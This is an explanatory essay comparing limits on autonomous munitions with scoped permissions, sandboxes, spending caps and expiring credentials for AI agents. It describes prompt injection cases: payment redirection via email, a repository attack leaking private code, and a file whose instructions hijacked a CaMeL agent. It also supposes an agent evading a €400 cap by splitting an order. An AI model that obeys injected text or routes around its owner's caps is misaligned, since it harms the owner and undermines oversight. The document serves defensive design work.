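# Engagement boxes compared with scoped permissions, budgets and expiring credentials for AI agents

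## What engagement boxes and agent permissions are

An engagement box is a set of limits on time, area, target class and often the number of engagements. Within these limits, a weapon may select and attack targets without further approval. A commander approves the box before the weapon acts out of contact. Agent permissions do a similar job for AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to complete tasks with little or no approval of individual steps. The permissions set which tools an agent can use, which files and addresses it can reach, how much it can spend and how long its access lasts. In both fields, a limit is any restriction that someone sets before the system acts.

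Engagement boxes and agent permissions developed separately. US forces have drawn boxes on maps for human aircrews since the late 1970s and have had a policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. Software permissions come from computer security, where the usual rule is least privilege, which gives a system only the authority its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. In both cases, a person has to decide beforehand what a machine may do, because nobody will approve each step. Both also serve human control, the requirement that people govern the use and effects of an autonomous system, though states and authors word this requirement differently.

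### Why a commander sets limits in advance

Weapons lose contact with their operators for ordinary reasons. An aircraft passes behind a ridge or out of radio range, an enemy jams the link, or the crew keeps radio silence to hide its position. Nobody can then recall the weapon or correct it if a bus stops beside the target, so people have to make any judgements about the attack before the link is lost.

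Some weapons can keep operating without a link to an operator. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis, describes the V2U, a Russian loitering munition (a one-way aircraft that circles until it finds something to strike). It can reportedly find, choose and attack targets without an operator. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, has a narrower ability. It detects radar emissions and attacks their source.

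The commander's knowledge at launch goes out of date while the weapon flies. A time limit caps how out of date it can get, since a road that was empty at noon may carry refugees at three. An area limit defines the ground the commander has to know about. The target class describes what the weapon's sensors look for, such as a type of radar signal or a ship's outline. It rules out objects that look different to the sensors, but a civilian object that looks the same could still be attacked. A limit on the number of engagements caps the damage if the other limits are wrong.

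These limits also depend on one another. A commander who can vouch for what is in a valley for the next twenty minutes may have no idea what will be there tomorrow, and a target class as broad as "any vehicle" might be tolerable only in empty desert. States in the UN expert group on autonomous weapons have discussed similar limits.

### The kill box

The similar-sounding "kill box" in US doctrine is a measure that opens a three-dimensional area to attack with less coordination among friendly forces. According to *Kill Box Update 2022* (Fillman and DeFore, 2022), planners in South Korea and West Germany drew the early ones as a grid for coordinating bombers, fighters, attack helicopters and artillery. In the 1991 Gulf War, air commanders used squares about 30 nautical miles long to keep aircraft apart as they hunted Iraqi ground forces. By the 2003 invasion of Iraq, every such square in the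 theatre was a kill box, whether or not anyone meant to attack in it, and what mattered in practice was whether the box was "open". While it was open, land forces kept their artillery fire there below an agreed altitude.

*Kill Box Update* (Neuenswander, Bielinski and Smith, 2008) describes kill boxes after doctrine writers clarified the rules in 2005. The commanders of a joint force's air, land or sea components establish and adjust a kill box in consultation with other affected commanders. They usually take its edges from a standard reference grid, but they can also follow terrain, list coordinates or draw a radius around a point. A blue kill box lets aircraft attack surface targets without further coordination with the headquarters that established it. A purple kill box also lets ground artillery fire into it, usually with an altitude restriction for the aircraft and a ceiling on the path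 of the shells.

A kill box is in effect from the time the responsible headquarters activates it until the headquarters cancels it. Fillman and DeFore recommend publishing each one on the airspace control order, the document that allocates airspace to units, which staffs in past large wars updated up to 12 times a day. Staffs still track by hand whether a given box is open, partly because of a software failure that went unnoticed for 15 years, until a review in 2020. The 2005 procedures relied on future updates that would let command systems handle kill boxes, but the program that generates the airspace control order stayed on a 2004 data format with no code for them. Units improvised, and the 2014 and 2018 editions of the procedures included instructions that the digital systems could not execute.

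A kill box is meant for human crews. A pilot inside it still finds and identifies each target and decides whether to attack, but can do so without first calling headquarters. An engagement box restricts a weapon that has no pilot, so it must also specify a target class, which a kill box does not. A commander could use both at once, with the kill box keeping friendly aircraft and artillery out of the weapon's way.

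### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Testing must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will complete its engagements within a time and an area that match what the commander and operator intend, and within any other relevant constraints. A weapon that cannot do so must terminate the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing.

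The 2023 revision added the limit on area. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, notes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the old text limited only time. He reads the new text as barring the department from fielding autonomous weapons that are "unbounded in time and geography". He also notes that the 2012 text said testing would "ensure" that weapons met such requirements, while the 2023 text asks only for sufficient confidence. Michael Horowitz, who then directed the Pentagon office that oversees the policy, told reporters that the revision was "not a major policy change" and that the directive prohibits no particular weapon, Breaking Defense reported.

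A weapon that is out of contact cannot obtain operator input, so it can only terminate the engagement. The rule on time and area contains no figures, and it doesn't mention target class or number of engagements, although both fit under "operational constraints".

Elsewhere, the directive uses target class to help decide how much scrutiny a weapon gets. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A munition that attacks any radar of a given type within a box therefore normally counts as autonomous. Homing munitions that lock on after launch are an exception, and stay semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that only the selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. In that case,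 the crew selects the target through tight control of place and timing.

Just Security's analysis describes a case that falls between these categories. A brigade launches a drone swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, and by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The swarm is still inside its approved area. The directive leaves open whether the brigade's selection of the formation extends to each tank that may have belonged to it.

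The directive requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. A substantial change to the algorithms, the intended targets or the operating environment requires new approval. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against equipment such as incoming missiles are exempt from this review. The directive does not cover mines, cyberspace capabilities or any system that is not a weapon.

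The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, gave the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense, 90 days to issue a further update, with a review every year. The deadline was September 3. On June 12 Gallego (2026), a US senator, warned the secretary in a letter that a rapid update could endanger American and allied personnel. He asked what would offset the risk if the new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed the judgement of commanders and operators. A Senate panel also approved rules on the subject, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

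The 2023 directive was still the latest public text on December 2, 2026. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), published that day, reports the timetable for a new four-star headquarters for drones and robots, and the milestones it lists do not include the directive. The Pentagon may have finished a revision without publishing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April 2026. That change became known in June through a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine raises the possibility that future wars will require "completely autonomous systems".

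### How an AI agent acts, and what restricts it

A typical AI agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program around it. The program sends the model a task and a list of tools, with each tool's name, description and required inputs. The model can only reply with text or other data. A reply can be a tool call, which is a request to run one function, such as sending a payment or editing a file. The program runs the function and returns the result to the model, which then makes another call or gives a final answer. This repeats until the task ends or something stops it, and one task may take a handful of calls or thousands.

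The model therefore cannot move money or delete a file by itself. It acts through the surrounding program, and often also through an outside service such as a bank, either of which can enforce a limit.

An allowlist is a list of permitted tools, addresses, files or recipients, and the program refuses everything else. It limits what the agent can request but does little to control what a permitted tool does once it runs. That matters a great deal if one of the tools executes any command the model writes. Engineers handle that case with a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files, networks and programs a process can reach, whatever the command.

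A spending cap limits money, computation or the number of actions, either per action or in total. A per-action cap stops one enormous order but lets a thousand small ones through. A total cap eventually stops the small orders, but one mistaken purchase can use up the whole allowance.

A scoped credential is a digital token that grants only named actions on named resources, usually for a set time. The outside service checks the token and refuses requests beyond its terms, so the restriction holds even if the agent's own program has a fault. A stolen token stops working when it expires. In security engineering, a capability is an unforgeable token that both names a resource and grants the right to use it. A program that works only through capabilities cannot send a request to a resource unless it holds a token for it.

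A limit is externally enforced when it is applied by a component that the limited system cannot change, whether that component is on board or remote. Examples include a bank that declines a payment and a separate circuit in a munition that disarms the warhead at a fixed time and that the targeting software cannot rewrite. An instruction to the model to spend no more than €400 is a weaker limit, because it works only if the model follows it.

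The table pairs the limits on a weapon with their nearest equivalents for an agent.

| Limit on the weapon | Counterpart for the agent | Where the pair comes apart |
|---|---|---|
| Time window | Expiry of a credential; maximum running time | An agent without a valid credential can simply stop. A munition at the end of its window is still in the air with a warhead. |
| Area | Sandbox; allowlist of addresses, files or accounts | Distance and fuel bound a weapon's reach. One permitted web address can lead on to many others. |
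| Target class | Allowlist of recipients, tools or types of purchase | A sensor matches appearances and can mistake one object for another. An allowlist usually matches an exact name or number. |
| Number of engagements | Spending cap in money or number of actions | A munition with one warhead has a cap built in. An agent has no cap until someone sets one. |
| Terminate or obtain operator input | Refuse the call, stop the run or ask a person | A person can often answer an agent within minutes. Nobody can answer a weapon out of contact. |

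### Two invented cases

The first case is an anti-radar loitering munition. A brigade commander wants to destroy a mobile air-defence radar that scouts have placed somewhere in a valley 50 km to the east. The munition flies at 2 km a minute and loses radio contact 30 km out, 15 minutes after launch. Its 12 km by 8 km engagement box covers the valley. The window opens when the munition enters the box, 25 minutes after launch, and lasts 40 minutes. The target class is the signal of one type of military radar. The munition carries one warhead, so it can attack only once. If it finds nothing, it disarms itself and crashes into a disused quarry inside the box. It carries fuel for 90 minutes, which leaves 25 minutes of flight, or 50 km, after its authority to attack ends. A civilian airport with its own radar lies 15 km beyond the eastern edge of the box.

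The second is a purchasing agent for a workshop that repairs farm machinery. It reads the mechanics' job sheets, checks the stock list, compares prices and orders parts. The owner has given it an allowlist of four suppliers and spending caps of €400 per order and €2,000 per week. It pays with a credential that works only for those suppliers and expires at six each evening. It runs in a sandbox with no access to payroll or customer records, and it can message the owner when an order falls outside its limits.

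### Differences that matter throughout

A mistaken strike kills people or destroys things and can't be reversed, whereas the workshop can return a wrong bearing for the price of postage. Software agents can also take irreversible actions, such as publishing a private file or paying a fraudster, so an operator has to sort an agent's actions by how easily someone can undo them. The consequences of stopping also differ. The purchasing agent can halt at any moment and leave a tractor idle for a day, but the munition has to come down somewhere, so its box includes a quarry.

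The munition also has an enemy who wants it to fail, so the directive requires testing against adaptive adversaries and lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure. The radar crew can switch off its transmitter and wait for the munition to run out of time. The purchasing agent deals mostly with suppliers who want to sell it parts, but it also reads web pages and emails written by strangers, and one of them may contain text meant to redirect its payments. Operators therefore need to consider attackers even when the task is peaceful.

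An agent can also plan around obstacles. The Harpy follows a fixed pattern, so its limits do not have to withstand attempts by the weapon to get around them. A language model may try another route to the same goal when a request is refused. If a mechanic needs a €700 hydraulic pump, the agent might order it as two half-kits at €350 each, both within the cap. It could do this without malice, simply because it has a goal and a choice of means. The difference would be smaller for weapons that plan their own missions.

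Copying an agent takes little more than the computation to run it. If the workshop runs ten copies and each keeps its own weekly count, together they can spend €20,000 under a €2,000 cap, so the cap should apply to the shared account. Munitions are easier to count because they cost money to build and someone has to launch them. They are getting cheaper, though, and the approved mission of the Autonomous Warfare Command, as Vincent quotes it, includes building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities".

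The two cases also fall under different law. Anyone who authorizes or operates an autonomous weapon under the directive must follow the law of war, applicable treaties, weapon safety rules and the rules of engagement, and lawyers must review the weapon before the department fields it. Even so, according to Just Security's analysis, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the attack on the tank formation would be accountable for unlawful strikes on the scattered tanks. The workshop owner is subject to ordinary commercial and data protection law, and no panel of officials reviews the agent before its first order.

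## Deciding how much authority to grant

The workshop owner decides alone how much the purchasing agent may do, while the brigade commander works under a directive and a chain of command. Both need to grant the least authority that still gets the job done, and computer security has had rules for working out that minimum since the 1970s.

### Least privilege and fail-safe defaults

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for protecting shared computers. One is least privilege, which the paper recommends because it limits the damage from an accident and reduces the number of programs to audit after a misuse. The paper gives the military need-to-know rule as an example.

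Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, a program has no access until someone grants it. "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" credits the principle to E. Glaser in 1965 and defends it by comparing the effects of mistakes. If a designer leaves an entry off a list of permissions, the system refuses access it should allow, and a user soon complains. An entry missing from a list of prohibitions lets a program do something it shouldn't, and perhaps nobody notices.

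The workshop's allowlist follows this principle. If the owner forgets a good supplier, a mechanic will say so within days, whereas a list of banned sellers would have to name every fraudster in advance. A target class is also a list of permissions, so the commander need not list every airport and weather radar within range. But the principle relies on someone noticing the refusal. If a munition has the wrong radar signal on file, it circles for 40 minutes and crashes into the quarry. The brigade may conclude that the radar had moved, so testers have to catch the error before launch.

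### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

On most computers, each file has an access control list of the accounts that may use it. A program requests a file by name, and the operating system checks whether the program's account is on the list. The program never specifies which of its permissions it means to use, because all of them apply to every request. Security engineers call this ambient authority. A program can instead hold its authority as capabilities, which Saltzer and Schroeder describe as tickets.

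*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story of how ambient authority goes wrong, set about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers.

1. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, in a system directory. Users could run it and name a file to receive debugging output.
2. Engineers wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so they made the compiler write to a statistics file in the same directory. For this they gave it a licence to write to any file there.
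3. The company's billing records were also in that directory. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output.
4. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which found the licence and allowed the write. The debugging output replaced the billing records.

The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the engineers added the licence. Hardy considered having the compiler check file names, but it would need a new check for every sensitive file added, and some users had good reasons to write to that directory. Tymshare then let a program choose between its two sources of authority, but some applications needed more than two, and files were not the only thing that needed protection.

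In a capability system, the compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file alone. A user who wanted debugging output would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for that file to pass. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls this property "no designation without authority" and argues that no system built on access control lists can have it.

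An AI agent can easily become a confused deputy because it acts with its owner's authority while reading text from people who don't have that authority. If the purchasing agent could pay any account, a supplier's email saying "our bank details have changed" would be enough to redirect the owner's money. This is prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in text a model will read.

### Narrowing a grant before passing it on

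A program that holds a capability may need to give part of it to another program. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a web credential designed for this purpose. Anyone who holds a macaroon can use it and add conditions, called caveats, but can't remove any.

The mechanism relies on a keyed digest, a short code computed from a message and a secret key. The service that owns the resource keeps a root key K and builds the chain as follows:

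- signature 0 = digest(K, identifier)
- signature 1 = digest(signature 0, "chunks 100 to 500 only")
- signature 2 = digest(signature 1, "read only")

A macaroon contains the identifier, the caveats and only the latest signature. Someone who holds signature 1 can compute signature 2, but nobody can compute signature 1 from signature 2, so the recipient can't remove the read-only condition. When a request arrives, the service recomputes the chain from K and checks that every caveat holds.

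In one example, an online forum holds a macaroon for a storage service, which lets it read and write 401 blocks of data until a set date. Without contacting the storage service, the forum gives one of its users a copy with further caveats that limit it to a single block, an earlier expiry and one network address. A caveat can also require fresh proof from a third party, such as an identity provider confirming that the user belongs to a group. The workshop could use such a caveat to require confirmation from the owner's phone for an unusual order.

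The designers concede that macaroons' only real advantages over older public-key credentials are speed and ease of adoption. Only the service that issued a macaroon can verify it.

Miller and colleagues point out that in an object-capability system, a program can pass a capability only to a program it can already reach. A designer who distrusts a component can therefore keep authority from it by never connecting it to a program that holds that authority. If the holder may need to withdraw access later, it can pass on a capability for a relay instead of the resource itself, and switch the relay off when needed.

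### Five levels of authority for an agent

A designer can narrow an AI agent's authority at five levels: the tools shown to the model, the tools available at each step, the arguments of each call, the data that comes back and what a sub-agent receives.

**Visible tools.** An agent summarising an email doesn't need tools that send, forward or delete email. In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) treat every visible tool as temporary authority. Their method shows a risky tool only when it lies on the shortest path to the goal and a trusted source has confirmed the authorization, for example when the user approves a recipient. In their own controlled benchmark, this eliminated injected calls to the high-risk tools that attackers targeted, while agents still completed tasks that needed such tools. They found a similar pattern with seven commercially hosted models.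 The protection failed when injected text could forge the authorization, and it also depends on the surrounding program refusing calls to hidden tools.

*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes an agent split into a planner, which writes out all the steps, and an executor, which carries them out with only the tools each step needs. If the steps are to add up a cost and then email the result, the executor has only the calculator during the first step and can't send anything. The planner finishes before the agent reads any outside text, so a malicious web page can't add a step.

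A permitted tool can still do harm if an agent calls it with the wrong arguments, and Iyer and Babu say their method does not prevent this. The plan-then-execute design has the same gap. If the plan is to find a company report and email a summary to the chief executive, whoever controls the report's web page can put a phishing message into that email. Engineers can use a policy language such as Progent to limit arguments like the amount, the recipient or the file path.

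**Returned data.** A tool that looks up one delivery date might return the customer's whole record, all of which enters the model's working text. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, put a firewall between the agent and outside services that translates replies into a fixed format and checks outgoing messages for private data.

**Sub-agents.** Zhang and colleagues also divide the agent itself. A persistent agent keeps the user's profile and creates a short-lived agent for each task, with only the data that task needs. When the task ends, the system discards the short-lived agent along with any malicious text it picked up, and filters the short-lived agent's answer before the persistent agent sees it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain that runs from a person to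 the organisation operating the agent, then to the main agent, its sub-agents and the tool. Authority should shrink or stay the same at each handover. The paper reviews 89 sources and names limits on the combined effect of many permitted actions as one of the main unsolved problems, of which the ten purchasing agents that each count their own spending are a small example.

### Fixed grants and grants narrowed at run time

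A static grant is fixed before work starts and has to cover every task the agent might receive. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, the code-hosting site. With one common kind of access token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can reach. It needs only two read-only tools in one repository to summarise the open issues there. Attackers reportedly exploited this kind of excess access by planting instructions in a public repository that led an agent to publish its user's private code.

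A token limited to reading one repository would have stopped the attack. But the next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after that might involve another repository. One option is to ask the user each time, though Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor whose users approved 93% of such requests. Another is to grant broad authority in advance and have software narrow it for each task or step.

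### CaMeL

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), published by Debenedetti and colleagues in 2025, narrows authority at run time by tracking where data comes from. It builds on an earlier design by Simon Willison that uses two language models. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools, and it returns values such as a price or a date. An interpreter runs the program and tags each value with its sources and with who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, the arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call. Debenedetti and colleagues call these tags capabilities, although they label data rather than grant access to a resource.

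Suppose the workshop's agent worked this way and a supplier's price page contained a hidden request for the customer list. The quarantined model might treat this as an instruction, but it can only fill in the value for "price", and the program has no step that sends customer data. If a value from the page ended up as the payee of an order, a policy could reject it because of its source. The supplier could still win the order by posting a false low price, since CaMeL tracks where a value came from but can't check whether it is true.

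*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a set of agent tasks with injection attacks built in, with comparable task performance. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL, using the newer model MiMo-v2.5 in at least some trials. With the policy checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but the share of ordinary tasks it completed collapsed. With the checks off, some attacks succeeded, including two on a task to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a loop that matched each instruction in the file to a tool, so the file's instructions controlled the agent.

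According to the same paper, two attacks succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation. In one, a document told the agent whom to pay, a case that CaMeL's designers had excluded from its threat model. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark's text matching counted that as an attack. The paper finds the same leftover cases in four independent systems and suggests that they mark a limit of tracking data flows. If the user asks an agent to pay whatever an invoice says, the invoice's author legitimately controls the payment. The workshop can avoid the problem by setting its list of payees before any invoice arrives.

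*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identified other gaps. For example, CaMeL trusts the initial request, and side channels such as timing can leak data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (October 2026) extends the analysis to several agents working together. If an attacker plants text in a database, a database agent and the main agent both receive it as tool output, which CaMeL treats as untrusted. The protection is weaker if one agent copies such text into the task it gives another, because the second agent may treat that task as a trusted request.

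### Why least privilege is hard for agents

An Android app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs and a reviewer can check them against the code. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains why this fails for agents. An agent's only specification is a sentence in ordinary language, and there is no fixed program to inspect because the model decides the steps as it goes.

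One example is a browser agent told to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for storing code, that the work is done. It needs permission only to open that issue and write in the comment box, but nobody can set those permissions until the user makes the request. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs different permissions, and by now it has read a page that strangers can write on. Software that works out the new permissions from everything the agent has read could be following instructions a stranger wrote. Wiping the agent's memory first avoids that risk but loses useful work.

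Sometimes an agent should also act on what it finds. If issue 745 depends on another issue, a good summary covers both, so the agent needs to read the second issue even though the user never mentioned it. An attacker's text can send the agent to another page in the same way. Christodorescu and colleagues say the two cases differ in where the instruction came from and how far it changes the task, but agents currently have little reliable information about the source.

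The munition's task, attacking one type of radar in one valley, is fixed before launch, and its designers can inspect the steps it follows. The commander can therefore work out the full extent of its authority in advance.

### Showing the planner what authority costs

Parkinson and colleagues propose a scheme called elastic least privilege, which puts a price on authority and shows it to the planner, the part of the agent that chooses its actions. The agent starts with a small baseline of authority and can borrow more within limits set by its owner. A ceiling rules out certain combinations altogether, such as combining untrusted text, sensitive data and a way to send things out or change them. Each extra grant expires, and a component outside the model issues and withdraws the credentials.

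Borrowed authority uses up a budget that refills over time. The amount used per minute is the power of everything borrowed, multiplied by a factor that rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination. In the paper's example, read access has a power of 1 and write access a power of 3. The factor is 1.5 when the agent has one of the three dangerous properties and 3 when it has two, and the component refuses the third however much budget remains. Repeated requests use extra budget. Giving up access doesn't remove the property that came with it, because the data may still be in the agent's working text.

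In one simulation, a coding agent has a budget of 600 that refills by 5 a minute. To fix a broken build, the agent borrows read access to the code at 1.5 a minute and diagnoses the fault. It then borrows write access for six minutes and returns both, having used 93 in total. Borrowing both for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240.

In a second run, an injected instruction tells the agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent borrows read access to eight private repositories before the budget stops it, and the owner receives one alert covering requests for 22 repositories. The ceiling blocks the attempt to publish. The budget limits how much authority the agent can hold and for how long, but the agent can read a secret in seconds, so Parkinson and colleagues use the ceiling to block irreversible actions or require individual approval for them.

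The simulation's numbers are illustrative, and nobody has shown that a language model would respond to such prices. Earlier schemes for human staff relied on people wanting to save their budget or avoid an audit, and an agent has no such motive by default. Some experiments have found that agents often pick a more powerful tool than they need. A model might ignore the prices, or economise so much that it fails the task. The enforced limits work either way, as long as the agent has no way to act that bypasses the component that issues credentials.

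### The purchasing agent's minimum

To find the minimum for the workshop, the owner can go through the steps of the job and ask what each one needs.

| Step | What the agent needs | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Read job sheets | Job number, part number and quantity for open jobs | Customers' names, phone numbers and bills |
| Check stock | Read access, and permission to add an "on order" line | Permission to change counts or delete lines |
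| Compare prices | A sub-agent that reads four suppliers' pages and returns a price and delivery date | A login at any supplier |
| Place an order | An order tool that takes a job number, a supplier and a quantity | Any choice of payee account or delivery address |
| Ask the owner | Messages to one fixed number | A general email account |

An owner can easily grant too little authority. With only read access to the stock list, the agent would find the same bearing missing the next morning and order it again, so it also needs permission to record what it has ordered.

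The order tool looks up the part number from the job sheet, which a mechanic wrote. This stops the agent from splitting the hydraulic pump into half-kits, because their part numbers aren't on any job sheet. The payee account and delivery address don't vary, so the tool takes them from settings that only the owner can change, and the agent doesn't need to supply them as arguments. The program can hide the order tool until the sub-agents have returned prices for a part on an open job.

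The agent reads web pages written by strangers and sends orders to the outside world, so the rule against combining all three dangerous properties means it must not also hold sensitive data. The sandbox already keeps it away from the customer records, but the job sheets also contain customers' names, so the program has to remove those names before the model reads the sheets.

### The munition's minimum

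The commander makes most of the equivalent decisions when choosing a weapon. A weapon that homes in on radar signals can't attack a bus, because a bus emits none. A munition with a camera and software that recognises vehicles could find a radar whose transmitter is off, but it could also mistake a crane lorry for one. Choosing the radar-homing weapon is like hiding a tool from an agent, and the choice can't be reversed in flight.

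Giving the munition more fuel also gives it more authority. It needs 65 minutes to reach the box and search it, but it carries fuel for 90. With fuel for 70 minutes, it would have 5 minutes left when its window closed, enough to fly 10 km in still air but not to reach the civilian airport. The smaller load leaves little margin for headwinds on the way in, so the commander would have to weigh the risk to the airport against the chance of a wasted launch.

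A target class of "any radar" would include the airport's. "Any military radar" is narrower but might include a neighbouring country's or a friendly unit's. Limiting the class to the signal of the one type the scouts reported is enough for the task, as long as no civilian or friendly radar in reach sends out a similar signal. The size of the warhead is the closest equivalent to the amount on a purchase order. Wrecking an antenna takes much less explosive than destroying the vehicle beneath it, and a smaller warhead puts fewer nearby houses at risk if the radar is parked in a village.

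Elastic authority is possible only for part of the flight. During the first 15 minutes, the brigade can narrow the box or call off the attack. After that, the munition's authority can expire on a timer, but the munition can't request more, so its baseline and envelope are the same. If the radar crew switches off its transmitter, the mission fails, whereas a purchasing agent that couldn't complete its task would message the owner.

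### A name on each grant

In military practice, one commander approves an engagement box and answers for it. A related idea in computer security is the principal, the entity that receives permissions, which Saltzer and Schroeder call "the unit of accountability". But a principal can be a program or a shared account. A macaroon shows which caveats apply but not who added them or why. Surapani and colleagues want every significant action by an agent to be traceable to a person, to stay within what that person delegated, and to be open to challenge afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three conditions.

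Naming a commander adds a person who knew the situation when granting authority and can later explain why the limits seemed right. In the workshop, a log might show that the agent used a valid credential to buy a €380 part, and the credential might renew every morning without anyone deciding to renew it. If the part was the wrong one, the mechanic who wrote the job sheet, the owner who set the cap and the company that built the agent could each blame another. The owner could settle who is responsible beforehand by recording a name, a purpose and an end date with each grant, and having the named person renew it.

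A grant can name one person and still require two to act. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of separation of privilege calls for two keys to unlock a mechanism where possible, and they cite nuclear weapons that fire only when two people both give the correct command. The second person guards against one person's error or bad faith, but the record should still show which of the two set the limits. Naming someone does not restrain the weapon or the agent during the task, and it helps little if the grant is too vague for anyone to tell whether the machine exceeded it. Just Security's example of the scattered tanks has this problem, because the commander is known but the extent of the approval is not.

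## Writing limits a machine can check

The limits on the munition and the purchasing agent are so far descriptions in ordinary language, and someone has to turn each one into a test that a program can run. This is easy for a closing time but hard for "a sensible purchase", so whoever sets the limits needs to know which ones the machine will test.

### Measurement, recognition and judgement

A program can check some limits by comparing one value with another: the time with six o'clock, a position with a set of coordinates, an amount with €400, or an account number with a list of four. The same input always gives the same result, and a reviewer can work out beforehand what the program will do with any input. The input may still be wrong. An enemy who sends false satellite-navigation signals can shift the munition's calculated position by kilometres. The person writing the limit also has to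 decide what to measure. A €385 part with €20 for delivery is within the owner's €400 cap only if the cap excludes delivery.

Other limits need recognition, which means deciding whether something belongs to a category, such as whether a signal comes from a certain type of radar or whether an email is fraudulent. The program compares sensor data or text with a pattern and accepts whatever is close enough. It will sometimes accept the wrong thing and sometimes reject the right one. A stricter threshold makes the first error less common and the second more common.

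Applying a limit that needs judgement means weighing facts against a purpose. Examples are the legal duty of proportionality, which forbids attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm, and a rule that the agent should make only reasonable purchases. Whether an action complies depends on facts that nobody listed in advance and on how much each of them matters.

| | Munition | Purchasing agent |
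|---|---|---|
| Measurement | 40-minute window; 12 km by 8 km box; one attack | €400 per order; four account numbers; expiry at six |
| Recognition | Signal of one type of military radar | Which number on a web page is the price of the right part |
| Judgement | Whether harm to people nearby would be excessive | Whether the part is worth buying at that price |

An engagement box combines all three. Before launch, the commander judges that attacking any matching radar in the valley would be acceptable at any moment of the window, and sets the box's numbers accordingly. In flight, the munition checks the numbers exactly and the signal approximately, but it cannot check the commander's judgement. If a family stops beside the radar after launch, every check still passes.

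### What a target class matches

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, calls the pattern that triggers an autonomous weapon a "target profile". The examples in its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) include the shape, speed, direction and infrared or radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The Harpy's profile is a radar emission.

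Suppose the munition in the valley stores three values for the radar it is looking for: the frequency, the length of each pulse and the number of pulses per second. A signal matches if all three fall within a set tolerance of the stored values. The munition may ignore the right radar if the tolerance is narrow and the radar's crew has changed the settings, but it may accept a weather radar if the tolerance is wide.

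The number of other transmitters matters as much as the tolerance. If the munition wrongly accepts 1 in 100 civilian radars and can pick up ten of them, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%, assuming the errors are independent. If it can pick up none, the chance is zero, however poor the matching. A commander can make up for weak recognition with a measured limit by drawing the box where nothing else transmits. In the invented case, the airport's radar is outside the box but the munition could pick it up from inside, so the program has to check the estimated position of the source as well as the munition's own.

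Even a perfect match shows only what kind of transmitter sent the signal. A friendly unit may have captured the radar, the enemy crew may be trying to surrender, or the signal may come from a decoy the enemy put on the roof of a clinic. The ICRC concludes that commanders must assess in advance whether every strike the weapon could make would be lawful, throughout the area and period in which it is active. They must also allow for reasonably foreseeable changes between activation and strike. In the ICRC's view, they can do this only under strict constraints that keep the number of possible outcomes small.

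### Military objectives by nature

The law of war allows attacks on objects only if they are military objectives, and an object can be one because of its nature, location, purpose or use. A warship qualifies by nature, and a civilian bus can qualify by use while it carries troops.

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) argues for restricting autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, using the example of a bus that carries soldiers in the morning and returns to civilian service before the strike. The bus's legal status has changed, but its shape, heat and speed haven't, so a weapon that matches those features can't detect the change. A tank or a military radar is much less likely to have become a protected civilian object by the time the weapon arrives.

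The restriction is close to how armed forces already use most of these weapons. According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use them only against targets such as missiles, military radars and warships, mostly where civilians are absent or kept out, and almost always with a human operator supervising in real time.

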